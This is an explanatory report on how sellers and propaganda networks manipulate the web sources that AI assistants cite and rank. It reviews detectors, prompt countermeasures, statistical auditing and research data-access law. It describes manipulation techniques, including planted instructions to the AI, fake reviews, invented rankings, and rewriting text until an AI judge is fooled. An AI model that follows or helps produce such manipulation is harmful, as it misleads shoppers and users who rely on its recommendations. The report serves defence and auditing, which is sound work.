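The FTC's draft statement is about companies that market AI systems. If a tracker shop publishes a false ranking and an assistant repeats it, the assistant's provider has not chosen to put another objective ahead of accuracy. The provider's mistake looks more like the errors that the FTC leaves out of the statement. The agency could still pursue the shop for deceptive advertising, but the draft does not expand its power to do so.

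The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, complains about this gap. In FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it calls the draft an important step but says it overlooks foreign governments that shape the sources assistants use. FDD wants providers to tell users when an answer relies heavily on material from an adversarial state, and compares this to disclosing who is behind an endorsement. (Leah Siskind, who studies AI at FDD, was blunter with CyberScoop, saying that the draft "is not addressing that at all".)

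Such a label would help someone whose assistant cites the Pravda network, if the provider recognises the source. It would not cover Clock Tower X's websites, because the firm works for Israel, which the United States does not treat as an adversary. A rule about any government's undisclosed role would be fairer and would cover both. It is also hard to justify accusing a provider of deceptively omitting something it didn't know. FDD's proposal on records is more practical: a company that advertises its assistant as reliable should be able to show where its main sources come from and how it chooses among them.

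xAI's account of the May edit raises a related problem. If an employee really slipped the instruction past the company's review, the employee deceived xAI as well as the people reading Grok's replies. But companies usually answer for what employees do in the course of their work, so xAI would have more trouble disclaiming responsibility than a provider whose assistant had picked up a stranger's false web page.

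## Software that tries to spot manipulated sources

Providers can find planted commands by searching link logs for words like "remember", or by comparing a file's extracted text with what a reader sees. Neither method would catch a visible, well-written page with an invented ranking of fitness trackers. Four papers from 2026 test software that reads the source text. The software does well against the manipulations it was designed to catch but much worse against others, and all the detectors flag some legitimate pages.

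### Wording that surprises a language model

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and estimates how probable each token was, given the ones before it. For a text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low, and a string of disconnected word fragments scores very high. Such strings appear because some manipulators use a program to search for any sequence that raises a product's ranking, whether or not it means anything.

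A manipulator can avoid this signal by having a chatbot write the text. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of raising a product in an AI model's ranking. Methods that used computed strings raised a description's perplexity to between 1.6 and 9 times the original. Methods that used fluent text gained more places, and they lowered perplexity because AI-written text is more predictable than what sellers write.

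A perplexity filter can therefore favour manipulated pages. Li and colleagues, who distinguish manipulation from optimization by intent, set a filter to flag 1% of a sample of honest pages. On their test pages, it flagged honest pages at nearly twice the rate of manipulated ones, 4.5% (252 of 5,544) against 2.4% (15 of 616). Each honest page was counted once for each of the seven rewriting tools in the test, so the 252 flags represent only 36 different pages.

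### Sales talk aimed at a machine

Another approach is to look for text that argues when it should describe. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, combine three signals, any of which is enough to send a product to the bottom of the ranking:

- **Perplexity**, measured in short stretches so that one odd passage stands out.
- **Persuasion**, for which GPT-4o mini scores the text on five devices: piled-up authorities, appeals to the crowd, urgency, running down competitors, and step-by-step reasoning that ends in "choose this".
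- **Inflated relevance**, meaning text that matches the search request suspiciously closely.

The researchers tested the system on Amazon product descriptions and web passages. The manipulated texts contained either a long argument for the product or a fake customer review. The system caught 89.6% of the arguments and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. The persuasion score alone caught just as many manipulated texts, with slightly fewer false alarms. Without it, the other two signals caught about 1% to 2%.

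Several facts make these results a little less convincing. Three of the paper's four authors had also helped devise the attack method, and the same small model wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text. The paper also lists TopCited.ai, a website that uses the tool. More importantly, the manipulated descriptions were so long that length alone separated them from honest ones almost perfectly. When the researchers trimmed them to a normal length, the system caught only 6.5% to 17.7%. However, the trimmed texts were also less effective, with about 18% getting their product into the top three, compared with 51% of the long ones.

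Manipulators can also replace sales talk with what look like facts. The system caught all 120 texts that invented certificates and endorsements, and all 120 that invented crowds of satisfied buyers. It caught 31% of those that exaggerated technical specifications, and one of 120 that listed every conceivable use for the product. A page claiming that a fitness tracker's battery lasts 90 days can contain no persuasive language, and the software cannot test the battery.

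Honest sellers also use sales talk. In the paper's first version, an early setting flagged about 170 of 200 honest descriptions of car products because ordinary phrases such as "better than OEM replacement" looked manipulative. The researchers then raised the threshold and reported no false positives. The current version, with more data and a different design, reports the 1.2%. The first version also caught 83% of fake reviews on product pages but under 1% on general web passages. The current version does better on web passages, but still separates honest from manipulated text a little less reliably there than on product pages.

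### Claims that match too well

Several pages that make the same claim in nearly the same words may have one author. The first version of *SCI-Defense* included a simple, related check that compared the descriptions of competing products. On its own, the check flagged 74% of honest descriptions. Honest descriptions of similar products often overlap, since almost every fitness tracker's page mentions heart rate, sleep and battery life. Yu and colleagues later dropped the check because it lowered detection.

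Repeated claims across different websites might be a better sign of GEO firms' campaigns, but manipulators can ask a chatbot to reword each article. Honest pages also repeat one another, as when shops copy a manufacturer's specifications or news sites reprint an agency report. Software would probably need to compare accounts, publication dates and clients as well as wording.

None of the four papers tests this. Each experiment has one manipulated page or product among honest competitors, so readers can infer little from the results about the "evidence chains" that Chinese GEO firms sell.

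### How much gets past a filter

Nimase and colleagues provide the most useful comparison of filters, because they measure what the manipulator still gains after filtering. They used 729 products and other texts, with Llama 3.1 8B as the main ranking model. One filter looked for 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice", and the other was an AI judge that decided whether a text was meant to influence a ranking system or inform a buyer. The keyword filter flagged 6% of the original texts, so the researchers set the judge to flag the same share.

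The table converts their results into places gained in a list of ten. The two filters together flagged 10% of the originals.

| Change to the description | No filter | AI judge | Keywords | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text found by automated trial and error | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining many styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added quotations | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
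| Computed, partly garbled text | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Using both filters helps because they miss different things. Even then, texts written by trial and error, with an AI writer testing each draft against the ranking model, kept nearly half their gain. The judge flagged 60% of these texts when Llama wrote them but only 22% when a larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, did, although the two models' texts gained about the same.

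The 6% is an average, and the rate varied widely between collections of honest texts. The keyword filter flagged 20% of a mixed set that included news, debates and web pages, and none in two small product catalogues. When the researchers set the judge's threshold on four collections and applied it to the fifth, it flagged 43% of the honest texts there. The fifth collection was a catalogue of only 30 items, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a shop in an unusual trade could face a false-alarm rate far above the average.

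These rates count only untouched originals as honest, so they leave out false alarms on honest edits. The judge flagged 76% of descriptions with added quotations, and a shop that adds genuine quotations from its customers makes the same kind of change. The judge may partly be reacting to the style of the AI that did the rewriting, so it might flag honest shops less often than that, but the study didn't measure this.

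### Why a truthful rewrite matters

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) focus on harm to shoppers. They wrote 600 shopping requests with firm requirements, such as headphones with at least 30 hours of battery life. For each request, they chose three products that were not the best match, and 97% of these failed at least one requirement. They rewrote a single page controlled by the seller and left the other sources truthful.

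The rewrites use seven basic techniques: falsely claiming to meet a requirement, leaving out a drawback, adding irrelevant praise, posing as an independent source, adding empty evidence, making the product more prominent, and giving instructions to the AI. Used alone or in combination, these make up 22 kinds of manipulation, eight of which imitate pages such as buyer's guides.

A manipulated page is often better organised than the original, so it might succeed just because it is easier to use. To test this, the researchers also made a truthful rewrite that used the same ten-line layout and kept the accurate claims and the drawback. The table shows how often the unsuitable product reached the model's top three. The last column averages the eight realistic kinds.

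| Model | Original page | Truthful rewrite | Manipulated page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2% | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 5.8% | 8.1% | 78.3% |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.4% | 12.7% | 90.9% |

Clear, truthful writing raised the figure by at most 2.3 points, so nearly all of the increase came from the misleading changes. A defence could therefore in principle remove most of the manipulator's advantage without penalising honest publishers for writing clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, was the least affected, but its figure still rose from 4.6% to 72.6%.

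However, "misleading" here covers more than false statements. Four of the eight realistic kinds in the study leave the line about the drawback unchanged. They worked about as well as the others because the page also prominently presented the product as a good match. Evidently, a model may still recommend the headphones even if the page says the battery falls short.

Good products usually stayed on the list despite the manipulation. With Gemma, the share of top-three lists that included one of the best matches fell only from 71% to 68%, but the share in which the first-placed product broke a firm requirement rose from 17% to 76%. A shopper who buys the first pair of headphones suggested probably won't get a suitable one, but may still find one by comparing all three.

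### Telling the assistant to be careful

Wen and colleagues then tried five countermeasures that a developer can add without retraining the model. The figures are percentage-point changes in how often the promoted product reached the top three.

| Countermeasure | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require clear support for important claims | −15.1 | −11.0 | −2.8 |
| Give a reason and source for each pick | −15.0 | +7.5 | +2.3 |
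| Check each product's claims before ranking | −29.7 | −39.2 | −17.7 |
| Compare all sources evenly | −11.5 | −4.5 | −3.2 |
| Disregard text that instructs the AI | −2.2 | +3.0 | −0.5 |

Having the model check claims before it ranks the products works best. The model lists the claims that matter about each product and notes whether the sources support them, contradict them or leave them open. Asking the model for reasons is less reliable, perhaps because it can easily find them in the manipulated page. Even after the claim check, the unsuitable product reached the top three 39% to 73% of the time.

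Warning the models to disregard instructions inside sources barely helped. Only two of the eight realistic kinds of manipulation used such instructions, and a manipulator can avoid this defence by leaving them out. The standard request in every test also already told the models to ignore them, so the extra warning could add little. The result therefore doesn't show that filtering out planted commands is useless.

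The researchers tested these countermeasures only on cases that contained a manipulated page, so they did not directly measure the harm to honest pages. Changes in recommendation quality offer indirect evidence. The claim check improved the overall ranking with Gemma and Qwen, but with Devstral it reduced the share of top-three lists containing a best match from 48% to 43%. Asking for reasons reduced the same share with Gemma from 68% to 50%. A claim check might also hurt a new company whose true claims appear only on its own website, since the model would find nothing to confirm them.

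### Demoting rewritten pages

GEO Defender, a system by Li and colleagues, works both before the assistant reads the sources and while it writes. It first retrains the program that orders search results, using pairs in which an honest page should rank above a page that a GEO tool has rewritten. It then gives the assistant written rules about signs of manipulation and signs that a page deserves protection. Another model drew up these rules by comparing successes with failures, including cases where the defence had rejected good pages.

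For each of 88 test questions, the researchers took ten web pages and had seven GEO tools rewrite one of them. The five models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, the defence reduced the share of answers citing the rewritten page from 50.3% to 6.2%. It also worked against four tools that were not included in its training.

The researchers tested whether the defences reduced citations of honest pages, using answers from a set with no rewritten pages as the baseline. Honest pages received 88% of their baseline citations with no defence and 94% with GEO Defender. A fixed warning in the prompt lowered this to 83% and stopped few manipulated pages. With GPT-5.5, the warning lowered it from 90% to 72%, so it made the model less likely to cite sources in general.

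The two parts of GEO Defender also differ in how much they reduce honest citations. With GPT-5.5, the retrained ordering alone cut citations of the rewritten page from 45% to 10% and kept honest citations at 99% of their normal level. Adding the written rules halved the remaining manipulation but lowered honest citations to 87%. For a provider that cares about small publishers, the retrained ordering alone looks like the better choice.

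These percentages are totals, so one honest page can gain citations while another loses them all. They also depend on counting every rewritten page as an attack, even though the rewriting keeps the facts. If a museum uses one of the same tools to make its opening hours easier for assistants to find, its page will look like the ones the system has learned to demote, but the test includes no such page.

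### What 15% accuracy means for penalties

The rows below show how much the defences harmed honest pages, where studies measured it. They come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nimase and colleagues found that even the choice of scoring script greatly affects results. When they scored the same texts under their own rules, one method's average gain fell to a fifth.

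| Defence | Effect on manipulation | Cost to honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (Li and colleagues) | Flags 2.4% of manipulated pages | Flags 4.5% |
| Three combined signals (Yu and colleagues) | Flags 90% to 96% of long attacks | Flags 1.2% |
| AI judge (Nimase and colleagues) | Flags 10% to 76% of the strongest rewrites | Flags 6% |
| Keyword filter (Nimase and colleagues) | Flags 19% to 74% of the same rewrites | Flags 6% |
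| Claim check (Wen and colleagues) | Cuts top-three places by 18 to 39 points | Not directly measured |
| GEO Defender (Li and colleagues) | Cuts citations of rewritten pages from 50% to 6% | Honest citations at 94% of normal, against 88% undefended |

A false positive rate of 5% sounds tolerable, but its effect depends on how common manipulation is. Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Suppose that 1% of pages are manipulated, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest pages. Out of 10,000 pages:

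- 100 are manipulated, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector flags 495 of them.

The detector has flagged 585 pages, but only 90 of them (about 15%) are manipulated. If the provider automatically penalized every flagged page, it would punish five or six honest publishers for each manipulator it caught.

The same imaginary detector would do better if manipulation were more common or false positives were rarer. If 4.5% of pages were manipulated, which was the paid Chinese network's share of the pages that assistants cited, about 46% of the pages it flagged would be manipulated. With the original 1% but a false positive rate of 1.2%, the figure would be about 43%. In both cases, more than half of the penalties would fall on honest pages.

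A provider could therefore use flags to decide which pages a person should review first. It could also have the assistant look for a second source before repeating a flagged page's claims. A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two AI judges that both mistake enthusiastic product descriptions for manipulation will tend to flag the same honest shops.

ICML could calculate the small chance that its hidden phrases would flag an honest reviewer, but nobody can calculate the chance that an honest web page will be flagged for sounding too persuasive.

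Publishers need a way to appeal penalties, and they can only appeal if they know about them. An assistant that stops citing a page doesn't notify the publisher. A useful notice would also give a reason. Yu and colleagues' system can provide one because it scores each persuasion device separately. A shop flagged for listing many certificates could respond by producing them, and the person deciding the appeal would have to check them because the software doesn't.

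Telling publishers why they were flagged also helps manipulators, who can change the offending sentence and try again. That is a fair reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but a poor reason to give no explanation. In the illustrative example, withholding explanations would leave 495 honest publishers guessing just to keep 90 manipulators from learning why they were flagged. Even with explanations, appeals would be a burden, especially for a small shop in a trade that the detector keeps misjudging. Setting separate thresholds for different kinds of pages before any penalties begin makes more sense than relying on appeals.

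### Outside the laboratory

Manipulators will adapt to these detectors. None of the attackers in *GEO-BENCH* tried to fool the AI judge, although earlier research has shown that planted text can deceive such judges. A GEO firm with access to a similar detector could rewrite an article until it passed, much as the benchmark's strongest method revised text until the product rose. The trimmed texts in *SCI-Defense* show how much a simple change can achieve even without such repeated revision.

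The tests also don't use the live web, where a manipulated page would first have to turn up in a search. In *SafeGEO*, that page is always among the sources. The researchers also replaced real product names with invented ones, so the models could not draw on what they had learned about the brands. Both choices may make manipulation look easier than it is. On the other hand, most test cases gave the model about 22 documents. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash only five, the promoted product reached the top three 99% of the time, which suggests that questions with few good sources are especially vulnerable.

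Manipulation is harder to detect when the text is both persuasive and true, and better software may not solve this problem. Suppose a tracker maker pays for an article with accurate statistics and real quotations, and an independent reviewer publishes one much like it. A detector that flags the first article for its style will probably flag the second as well, and both will pass fact-checking. Only the first was paid for, and evidence of the payment is more likely to turn up in contracts and publishing records than in the article's wording.

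## Detecting influence by asking the same question many times

A paid article can look exactly like an honest one, but anyone can record what assistants recommend and look for the change its buyer wants. Suppose ChatGPT recommends other brands of fitness tracker in August, a tracker company hires a GEO firm in September, and ChatGPT recommends that company's tracker in October. The campaign may not have caused the change, because ChatGPT might have given both answers on the same afternoon.

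### How much the answers vary

*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. Each assistant was asked each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, for a total of 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same question from the same assistant and country listed a different item first 32% of the time. Sometimes the two lists contained the same items in a different order.

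Answers looked even less stable in an earlier study by the marketing companies SparkToro and Gumshoe. Its 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. The 1% figure in that title counts only exact matches, so a list of ten with one different brand counts as a new list. The researchers also found that the share of answers naming a brand was more consistent than the brand's position in the list, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*.

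Little of this variation comes from changes on the web. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) compared the sources that four assistants cited for 32 questions. Of all the sources in two answers from consecutive days, 34% to 42% appeared in both. The overlap was 32% to 43% for answers less than 24 hours apart, so waiting a day made almost no difference.

Different assistants also give different answers to the same question. When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini listed Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. Someone who asked ChatGPT in August and Perplexity in October could mistake the difference between the assistants for the effect of an influence campaign.

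### The error in a visibility rate

If the tracker appears in 15 of 30 answers, its measured visibility rate is 50%. The standard error shows how far such a figure typically falls from the true rate by chance. For a rate p measured over n independent answers:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 30 answers and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% range extends about 18 points (1.96 standard errors) each way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 68%.

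Thirty runs is the minimum in the Chinese GEO standard published in September 2026. As Search Engine Journal explains, it applies at the finest level that a vendor reports. A vendor that gives clients a daily figure for each assistant needs 30 runs per assistant every day. The standard also contains a table of errors, taken from a 2025 industry report, which departs from the formula. For a true rate of 50%, the figures in percentage points are:

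| Runs | Standard error as published | Standard error by the formula | 95% range by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 22 | ±44 |
| 10 | 16 | 16 | ±31 |
| 30 | 8 | 9 | ±18 |
| 60 | 5 | 6 | ±13 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | ±10 |

A vendor relying on the published figure for 100 runs would think its measurement more than twice as precise as it is. The table also gives different errors for true rates of 20% and 80%, which should be equal because p(1 − p) is the same for both. If repeated answers tend to resemble one another, for instance because a provider reuses search results, the real errors are larger than the formula gives.

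The minimum is still much better than five runs. With five, a brand that really appears in half of all answers will score 20% or less about one time in five. Some researchers recommend seven or eight runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the item an assistant most often puts first, if it led the runner-up by at least 40 points. When the gap was 10 points or less, eight runs found the leader only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time.

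The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. ChatGPT named Burke's invented deodorant in all four answers, and the formula gives an error of zero for that result. Small samples like hers therefore need an exact method. The formula also covers only chance variation in the answers to one question, on one assistant, during one period. The same limit applies to the 13 repeated questions in the audit of Russian propaganda.

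A large sample from a single day can mislead too. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent about 200 queries on bird feeders to Gemini each day for nine days. In one day's sample, National Geographic received 3.2% of the citations, with a 95% range of 2.4% to 4.2%. That was about six times its nine-day average of 0.5%.

### From 6 answers in 30 to 14

Suppose an investigator asks ChatGPT for the best fitness tracker 30 times before the campaign and 30 times afterwards. The client's tracker appears in 6 answers the first time (20%) and 14 the second (47%). Across both periods it appears in 20 of 60, or 33%. The usual test divides the rise by the standard error that would apply if the true rate had stayed at 33% throughout:

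z = (0.467 − 0.200) / √(0.333 × 0.667 × 2/30) ≈ 2.2

A z of 2.2 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would turn up about 3% of the time. That is below the conventional limit of 5%, but it does not mean there is a 97% chance that the campaign worked. The size of the rise is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 4 to 50 points. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small samples, gives a p-value of 0.054, just over the limit. It would be sensible to collect more answers.

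With only ten answers in each period, a rise from 2 to 5 is inconclusive (z = 1.4, p = 0.16), although the change from 20% to 50% looks more impressive. The test doesn't rule out influence by the GEO firm either, because ten answers are too few to detect most real changes. A rise from 20% to 30% could be worth a lot of money to a seller, but detecting it with 80% reliability takes about 290 answers in each period.

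If a regulator monitors 50 brands and none of their true rates has changed, a 5% limit will still produce two or three false alarms on average. The regulator could divide the limit by 50 and accept only p-values below 0.001. The rise from 6 to 14 would then no longer be significant, though the same two rates would be if each were measured over about 70 answers. The regulator could also use the first round only to flag brands, then test those brands again on fresh answers. ICML also allowed for multiple tests when it calculated its family-wise error rate.

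The investigator also has to decide on the number of runs beforehand. In Sielinski's tests of OpenAI's search, the uncertainty range around a source's share sometimes narrowed as more answers came in and then widened again. Anyone who stopped while the range was narrow would have overstated how certain the result was. For the same reason, the answer that first made someone suspicious should not count towards the test.

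Busch-Geertsema and colleagues advise measuring the answers to many questions before and after the campaign. Repeating one question can't show whether the campaign affected the answers to others. If the tracker's visibility score rose on 15 of 20 questions and fell on five, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, assuming the questions vary independently. The choice of questions also matters, because the researchers' own questions got more stable answers than questions from existing collections, which include real users' prompts.

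### From a change to a cause

Something other than the GEO firm's work may have caused a real rise. For example, a respected magazine may have praised the tracker, or OpenAI may have changed how ChatGPT searches.

Comparison brands help separate these explanations. Suppose a similar tracker, whose maker bought no articles, goes from 9 answers in 30 to 12. Subtracting its 10-point rise from the client's 27 leaves 17 points that the campaign might explain. But all four measurements contain errors, and if those errors are independent, the 95% range around the 17 points is about 33 points each way. The investigator would therefore need several comparison brands, or many more than 30 runs.

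Comparing the client's tracker with rival trackers can also be misleading. If ChatGPT lists only a few products, adding the client's tracker pushes a rival off the list, which makes the campaign's effect look bigger than it is. A comparison with brands from an unrelated category, such as headphones, avoids this problem but won't show a change that affects only trackers.

An update to the model or its search system should affect many brands at about the same time. Part of Reddit's drop in ChatGPT's citations coincided with such a change. Measurements over many days, unlike just one in August and one in October, can show whether the tracker rose on the day of an update or after the articles appeared. Sielinski found that the ranking of Gemini's sources drifted within nine days on all three topics he studied, so the baseline period needs to be long enough to show how much the answers normally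 change.

The investigator can then check whether the answers that name the tracker cite the GEO firm's articles. Such citations are worth following up, but they don't prove that the articles influenced the answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers with more sources in common were only slightly more alike. Two ChatGPT answers could differ even when they came from the same search query and cited the same websites. A missing citation doesn't rule out influence either, since the assistant may have read an article without citing it.

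The most direct test is to remove the suspect article in a controlled copy of the search:

1. Save the pages that ChatGPT cited, including the suspect article.
2. Turn off web search and give the saved pages to the same model, with the question about trackers, 100 times.
3. Do the same another 100 times with a neutral article of similar length in place of the suspect one, mixing the two kinds of run in random order.
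4. Compare the tracker's visibility rates.

The neutral article keeps the number of pages the same, so the investigator doesn't mistake the effect of having fewer sources for the effect of the suspect article. If the tracker appears in 60 answers with the suspect article and 20 without it, the article clearly can change the recommendation. But the copy lacks any pages that ChatGPT read without citing, and it may lack instructions that OpenAI adds to the public version, so it can't prove that the article caused the rise in October. A website owner could run a more realistic test by taking the article offline for a few weeks, unless copies of it remain online elsewhere.

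### From a cause to an actor

Even if an article caused the rise, that doesn't show who paid for it. The tracker maker benefits, but so does a shop with 5,000 trackers in stock. A rival could also plant clumsy praise to get the maker penalized.

Technical traces can link websites to each other, as they did with the Pravda network, but some traces are more useful than others. Thousands of unrelated sites may use the same template or hosting company, but unrelated operators rarely share a private server. Even by tracing a server, investigators can at best identify whoever runs the sites, which in a commercial campaign is probably an agency rather than the company that hired it.

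Contracts and payments connect the agency to its client, but most agencies, unlike Clock Tower X, don't have to file them publicly. Regulators and courts can often demand invoices that researchers can't, and a few good technical traces can help justify the demand.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Whether visibility changed | Anyone |
| Cited pages and their dates | Which articles may have contributed | Anyone |
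| Shared servers, layouts and accounts | Which sites belong together | Anyone, in part; hosting companies know their customers |
| Contracts, invoices and publishing records | Who ordered and paid for the articles | The client, agency and brokers; regulators can often demand them |
| Search queries and pages retrieved but not cited | How an article reached the model | Mainly the provider |
| Dates of internal changes to the model or search | Whether an update explains the change | The provider |
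| Number of users who received the recommendation | How far it spread | The provider |

(Some assistants display their search queries, so outsiders can see part of that evidence.)

A regulator that has the contract for a made-up ranking may not need repeated tests, since Chen and Zhu argue that false advertising doesn't depend on what assistants answered. Researchers, by contrast, can produce good statistics about the answers but usually can't see the payment or the provider's logs.

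Commercial monitoring services don't fill this gap. According to IAB (2026), an American trade body for digital advertising, more than 20 companies sell tools that measure visibility in AI answers, and their methods can produce different results for the same brand. Its guidelines distinguish "directional" data, which can show a trend, from "decision-grade" data, which must meet stricter requirements on sample size and reproducibility. In November 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched a platform for monitoring the effects of GEO. Yicai lists eight partner companies, including Sohu. GEO firms publish on Sohu's website, which is a reason to let independent researchers check the platform's figures.

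### What researchers can demand in Europe

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to access data from very large platforms and search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect both to cover ChatGPT, whose extra duties under the Act start in January 2027.

Article 40(12) covers data that is already publicly accessible on a service's interface, and researchers apply to the company for it. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that researchers must be independent of commercial interests, protect personal data and need the data for research on systemic risks. A rival tracker maker could not use this route to investigate its competitor, because it has a commercial interest.

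This right has been hard to use. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports the Commission's finding that X accepted only 4.7% of requests. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the Hungarian elections, and confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country. X later promised free access and agreed to state in its terms that eligible researchers may scrape public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, warns that few details are public and that researchers can learn the rest only by applying.

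It is less clear what counts as public data on ChatGPT, because it writes each answer for one person. The most useful interpretation for visibility studies would let researchers send thousands of questions automatically. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues had to collect answers through a commercial web-data company. But Article 40 doesn't define "data", and platforms tend to read the word narrowly to mean ready-made sets of anonymous totals, according to a summary of Annabell's *Regulating a floating signifier* (2026).

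Article 40(4), which came fully into effect in October 2025, covers data that the public can't see, such as which pages a search retrieved. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles requests about companies established in Ireland, which include most of the largest services. The law firm Matheson's briefing, *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, describes the procedure. The regulator assesses the researchers and their project, then sends the company a reasoned request. The company can ask for changes, and mediation may follow. The regulator can withdraw access if the researchers no longer meet the conditions.

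When Matheson wrote the briefing in 2026, the Irish regulator had not yet issued such a request and had reportedly rejected one application. In the first week of the new rules, AlgorithmWatch had applied for data on how many people still visit websites after reading Google's AI Overviews. Researchers studying paid rankings in ChatGPT would probably face a similar wait, and the model might have changed by the time the data arrived.

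British law gives such powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In October 2026 a London court upheld its demands for information from Meta, X and TikTok, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The companies complained about high costs, but they had not shown how much extra work the demands themselves caused. The powers also cover regulated search services. But Ofcom has them for its work under the Online Safety Act, so they would not obviously help with an ordinary paid recommendation for a fitness tracker.

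### Privacy and trade secrets

Providers have good reasons not to share all their data, because people ask assistants about illnesses, debts and divorces, and a conversation can identify someone even without a name. But researchers who study paid rankings don't usually need the conversations. OpenAI could report how often ChatGPT retrieved each suspect page in answers about fitness trackers each week, leaving out pages or questions with very few users. Researchers could then see when ChatGPT started retrieving an article and how widely it spread.

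Researchers who use a provider's totals have to trust its counting, and data supplied by platforms has often been incomplete. Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, cites findings that research interfaces left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore page and a quarter of the videos in TikTok's main feed. Researchers could check a provider's totals against their own repeated questions. They could also ask volunteers to donate their conversations, since European data-protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them. Volunteers aren't a random sample, and the files companies send are often incomplete, but donated conversations show what real people asked.

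The trade-secret objection is strongest for the formulas that rank sources, because competitors could copy them and a GEO firm could use them to design its next article. Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask for a data request to be changed if it would seriously endanger the company's trade secrets or the security of its service, but the company must propose another way to supply suitable data. For example, researchers could work on the company's own computers and take away only their results. They rarely need the formulas to study covert influence. A dated list of the pages retrieved would often be enough, and it is hard to see why the number of times ChatGPT read a public web page should be a trade secret.
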